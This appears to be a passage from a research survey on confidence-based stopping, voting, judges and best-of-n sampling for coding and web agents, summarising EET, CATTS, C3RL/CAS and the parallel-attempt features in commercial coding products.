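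| Rating | Agentless, GPT-5-mini | Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 8.7% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| 40–80 | 24.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
| 80–90 | 36.5% | 46.5% | 47.0% | 52.1% |
| Above 90 | 63.6% | 78.2% | 88.7% | 92.6% |

A rating above 90 also means different things in different agents. Suppose a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a correct one does good ($L = 4$), so the cutoff for submitting is an 80% chance of being correct. With GPT-5-mini, submitting the top-rated patches gains an average of 0.44 per patch for Trae Agent but loses 0.82 for Agentless. The same model gave both sets of ratings, so a developer has to check the threshold again for each agent.

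When a wrong patch gets a high rating, the agent also stops before making further attempts that might have produced a correct one. This loses a success only if a later patch would have been correct and the selector would have chosen it. Such losses were rare for Trae Agent, where early stopping lowered the success rate by only 0.4 points compared with using the records alone. But the success rate is sensitive to the threshold. On 100 other issues that Guo and colleagues used for tuning, lowering the threshold from 90 to 85 reduced the number solved from 28 to 25 and the total cost only from $31.20 to $30.20. At 80, the agent solved 21.

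The lower threshold limits spending on tasks that look too hard. A poor first patch is some evidence of a hard task, as in the earlier example where half the tasks were impossible. EET still submits a patch when every rating is below 40, which doesn't lower its SWE-bench score. Outside the benchmark, though, a patch with a 9–14% chance of being correct is worth submitting only if $L$ is below about 0.10 to 0.16. A user who wants to avoid wrong patches would need to add a separate threshold for aborting.

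### A judge for disputed actions

An agent can also gauge its confidence by how much its own samples disagree. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, using agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. At every step, their system, CATTS, samples several proposals for the next action, such as clicking a link or typing a search. A language model groups typed proposals that mean the same thing, and the system counts the votes for each action.

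If action $a$ receives a share $p(a)$ of the votes, the entropy of the vote is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

It is zero when all proposals agree and grows as the votes spread out. The margin is the most popular action's share of the votes minus the runner-up's share. The next table gives both measures for the possible splits of five votes among up to three actions.

| Votes | Entropy | Margin |
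|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 0.0 |

If the entropy is high or the margin is low, CATTS calls the same model once more, as a judge, to pick an action. Otherwise it takes the most popular action. The best version on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, calls the judge when the margin is below 0.5, which with five proposals means that fewer than four agree.

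Lee and colleagues also used Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites. Its runs are longer, averaging 17 steps instead of 8 to 12. A language model judges whether each run succeeded. The next table gives the success rates and average tokens per task.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
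| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Judge at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Judge when margin is low | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |
| Judge when entropy is high | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, CATTS used fewer tokens than voting despite the extra judge calls, probably because better choices made the runs shorter. It still used four times as many tokens as an agent that samples one proposal per step.

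The 47.9% figure somewhat overstates performance because the researchers chose the best of seven thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure it. The average over all seven was 45.6%. On two other models, with a threshold of 0.5, the gain over voting was 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.1 points for Qwen3.5-122B.

On Online-Mind2Web, voting got steadily worse as the number of proposals rose from 1 to 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for a good action split when the model words it in different ways. On a third benchmark, voting without the grouping step lowered the success rate from 83.3% with one proposal to 80.1% with 32. But the Online-Mind2Web runs already included grouping, so split votes can explain the decline there only if the grouping missed many equivalent actions. Voting also amplifies any mistake that the model makes more often than the right choice, and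 this can happen many times in a run of 17 steps.

### Why judging hurts when votes agree

A judge changes the result only when it overrules the most popular action. Suppose it corrects half of the wrong majorities but overturns 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 choices, it fixes 25 and spoils 5 if the majority is right half the time, but fixes 5 and spoils 9 if the majority is right 90% of the time. By the formula given earlier for repairing a patch, this judge helps only when the majority's chance of being right is below $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or about 83%.

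In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery store. Nine of the ten proposed actions were to scroll down, which would have revealed the right category. The judge chose to open "Pantry Staples" instead, and the run failed.

Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs that used a judge at every step. Of the runs in which the judge never overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7, 46.9% succeeded, compared with 35.0% of those with at least one such override and 29.6% of those with two or more. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, since runs that are already going badly tend to be longer and give the judge more chances to overrule the vote. A comparison of the two methods on tasks with similar entropy is more convincing. The judge's success rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than voting's where votes mostly agreed, and 4 to 6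 points higher where they were more divided.

If all five proposals result from the same misunderstanding, the margin is 1 and CATTS never calls the judge. It also draws the same number of proposals at every step, so confidence only affects whether it calls the judge. When the researchers drew ten proposals per step, all ten agreed in about 40% of steps. An agent could save tokens by drawing two or three first and adding more only if they differed.

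### Confidence trained to control sampling

In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately, then used the stated confidence to decide how many answers to draw. They tested the method on single questions in mathematics, science and logic, not on long agent runs.

The training method C3RL has the model give an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer. It also gains 0.1 if its confidence matches the result, meaning above 5 for a correct answer or at most 5 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 otherwise. A model trained only for calibration can score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. To discourage this, C3RL adds 0.5 points when the model solves a question that it missed in all ten tries before training, and deducts 0.5 when it misses one that it solved in all ten.

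For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of text questions, training with C3RL reduced the average calibration error from 0.337 to 0.107 and raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.696. Training with the correctness reward alone left both almost unchanged, at 0.300 and 0.550. Another method, which rewarded only calibration, reached a higher AUROC of 0.761, but the model answered only 56.6% of questions correctly, compared with 64.5% for C3RL.

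The sampling method, CAS, draws answers one at a time and adds up the confidence behind each distinct answer, counting a rating of 10 as 1 and a rating of 5 as 0.5. Let $c_1$ be the highest total and $c_2$ the second highest. CAS stops when

$$\frac{\int_0^{0.5} x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}$$

reaches a chosen threshold, and returns the leading answer. If each unit of confidence were an independent vote, this would be the probability that the leader is truly more common than the runner-up. When all answers agree, $c_2$ is zero and the expression simplifies to $1 - 0.5^{\,c_1+1}$.

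With a threshold of 95%, CAS stops after four identical answers if each has a confidence of 10, and after seven if each has a confidence of 5. If there is also one different answer with a confidence of 10, CAS needs six matching answers at that confidence instead of four. Four are still enough if the different answer has a confidence of 1.

Yang and colleagues compared CAS with Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method that applies the same formula to plain vote counts. They adjusted both thresholds so that each method matched the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers, then measured how many answers each method needed.

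| Test questions | Accuracy | Answers drawn, plain counts | Answers drawn, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 67% | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text questions | 78% | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Questions with images | 58% | 15.2 | 7.1 |

Stopping early based on plain counts accounts for most of the saving, reducing the number of answers from 64 to between 13 and 15. Using confidence cuts that number by a further 20–60%. Confidence helped little over plain counts when the model had not gone through C3RL, or when the budget was below eight answers. The budget limit matters for coding agents, which rarely make more than eight attempts at a task.

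On the other text questions, CAS stopped within four answers when the model was confident. Drawing 64 answers would have changed accuracy on those questions by less than 0.2 points, but would have raised it from 49.0% to 54.5% on the remaining questions. CAS therefore draws the most answers where they help most, though many of those questions are still answered incorrectly after 64 answers. Unlike EET, CAS has no lower threshold for abandoning them.

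A rule based on agreement also needs several answers before it can stop. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, compared such a rule with a trained verifier that scores each answer separately and can stop after the first. In the Countdown task, a small model had to reach a target number by combining four others. On puzzles where the model's attempts included both right and wrong answers, the verifier chose correctly 76.7% of the time after an average of two draws, while a vote across all 32 draws was correct 75.3% of the time. On GSM8K, the verifier had a clear advantage only when the number of draws was small. The verifier did best on Countdown, where a trained verifier isn't needed because a program can check the arithmetic.

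### Repeated attempts in coding products

Coding products also offer best-of-n, but they leave the number of attempts to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented Codex as a cloud coding agent that works on many tasks in parallel. OpenAI later let it make several attempts at the same task so that users could explore solutions and "pick the best approach", according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

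*Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (April 2026), an independent guide, explains how this works from the command line. The user sets the `--attempts` option to request up to four runs, each in its own isolated environment, then chooses among the results. *Complete Codex CLI reference*, another independent guide, still listed cloud tasks in November 2026.

Some users ask another model to choose among the candidates. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a customer describes requesting four versions, pasting the patches into a separate chat with GPT-5 and asking which best fits the original request. The customer asked OpenAI to build this comparison into Codex.

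Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, added such a judge in version 2.2 in December 2025. According to Cursor, the judge evaluates the runs after all the parallel agents have finished, recommends one and explains why in a comment. It therefore doesn't affect how many runs the user pays for. A month later, a user asked in *How to access multi-agent judging?* why no verdict had ever appeared, and the reply mentioned a known display bug. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026).

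Mux, a tool from the company Coder for running coding agents, also waits for every run to finish. It then combines their results into one, so the final answer may differ from every candidate.

Drawing all the attempts at once uses more compute than drawing them one at a time, but it saves time. Suppose an agent solves every task 70% of the time and has a perfect check. Four parallel attempts use four runs and take about as long as one. Drawing up to four attempts one at a time succeeds just as often and uses only 1.4 runs on average, but about 3% of users wait for four runs in a row. Drawing in small batches is a compromise. Yang and colleagues describe a version of CAS that calculates how many more fully confident, agreeing answers it would need to stop, then draws that many at once. With a threshold of 95% and one answer at a confidence of 10, it would draw three more.

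### Repeated attempts in benchmark scores

AI companies also use best-of-n to raise their benchmark scores. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists Anthropic's official results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified as 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel computation. To get the higher figure, Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The number of attempts did not depend on the model's confidence, and Anthropic did not disclose that number.

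Trae described a similar method for an earlier result with Claude 3.7. It first removes patches that fail regression tests, but keeps them all if none pass. A selector then groups patches with equivalent code and favours the largest group. Trae acknowledges that the filter can discard a correct patch, as it would in the Django permissions issue.

Extra attempts and selection together added 4.8 points to Anthropic's score. Judging the selector would also require the coverage of those attempts, meaning the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved. Verdent's agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 76.1% of the tasks on one attempt, and its coverage with three attempts was 81.2%. Because Verdent used a different agent, its coverage can't be used to judge Anthropic's selector.

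Even less evidence is public for the products. OpenAI and Cursor have announced their features without reporting how often the chosen patch is correct, how often it beats the first attempt, or how often every attempt is wrong. Both companies could learn much of this from ordinary use by recording which candidate the user applied and whether the change survived review. Such records would also show whether a score given after the first attempt predicts the value of a second one, which a company needs to know before its product can set the number of attempts itself. Iyengar's planner needs similar data from its pilot.
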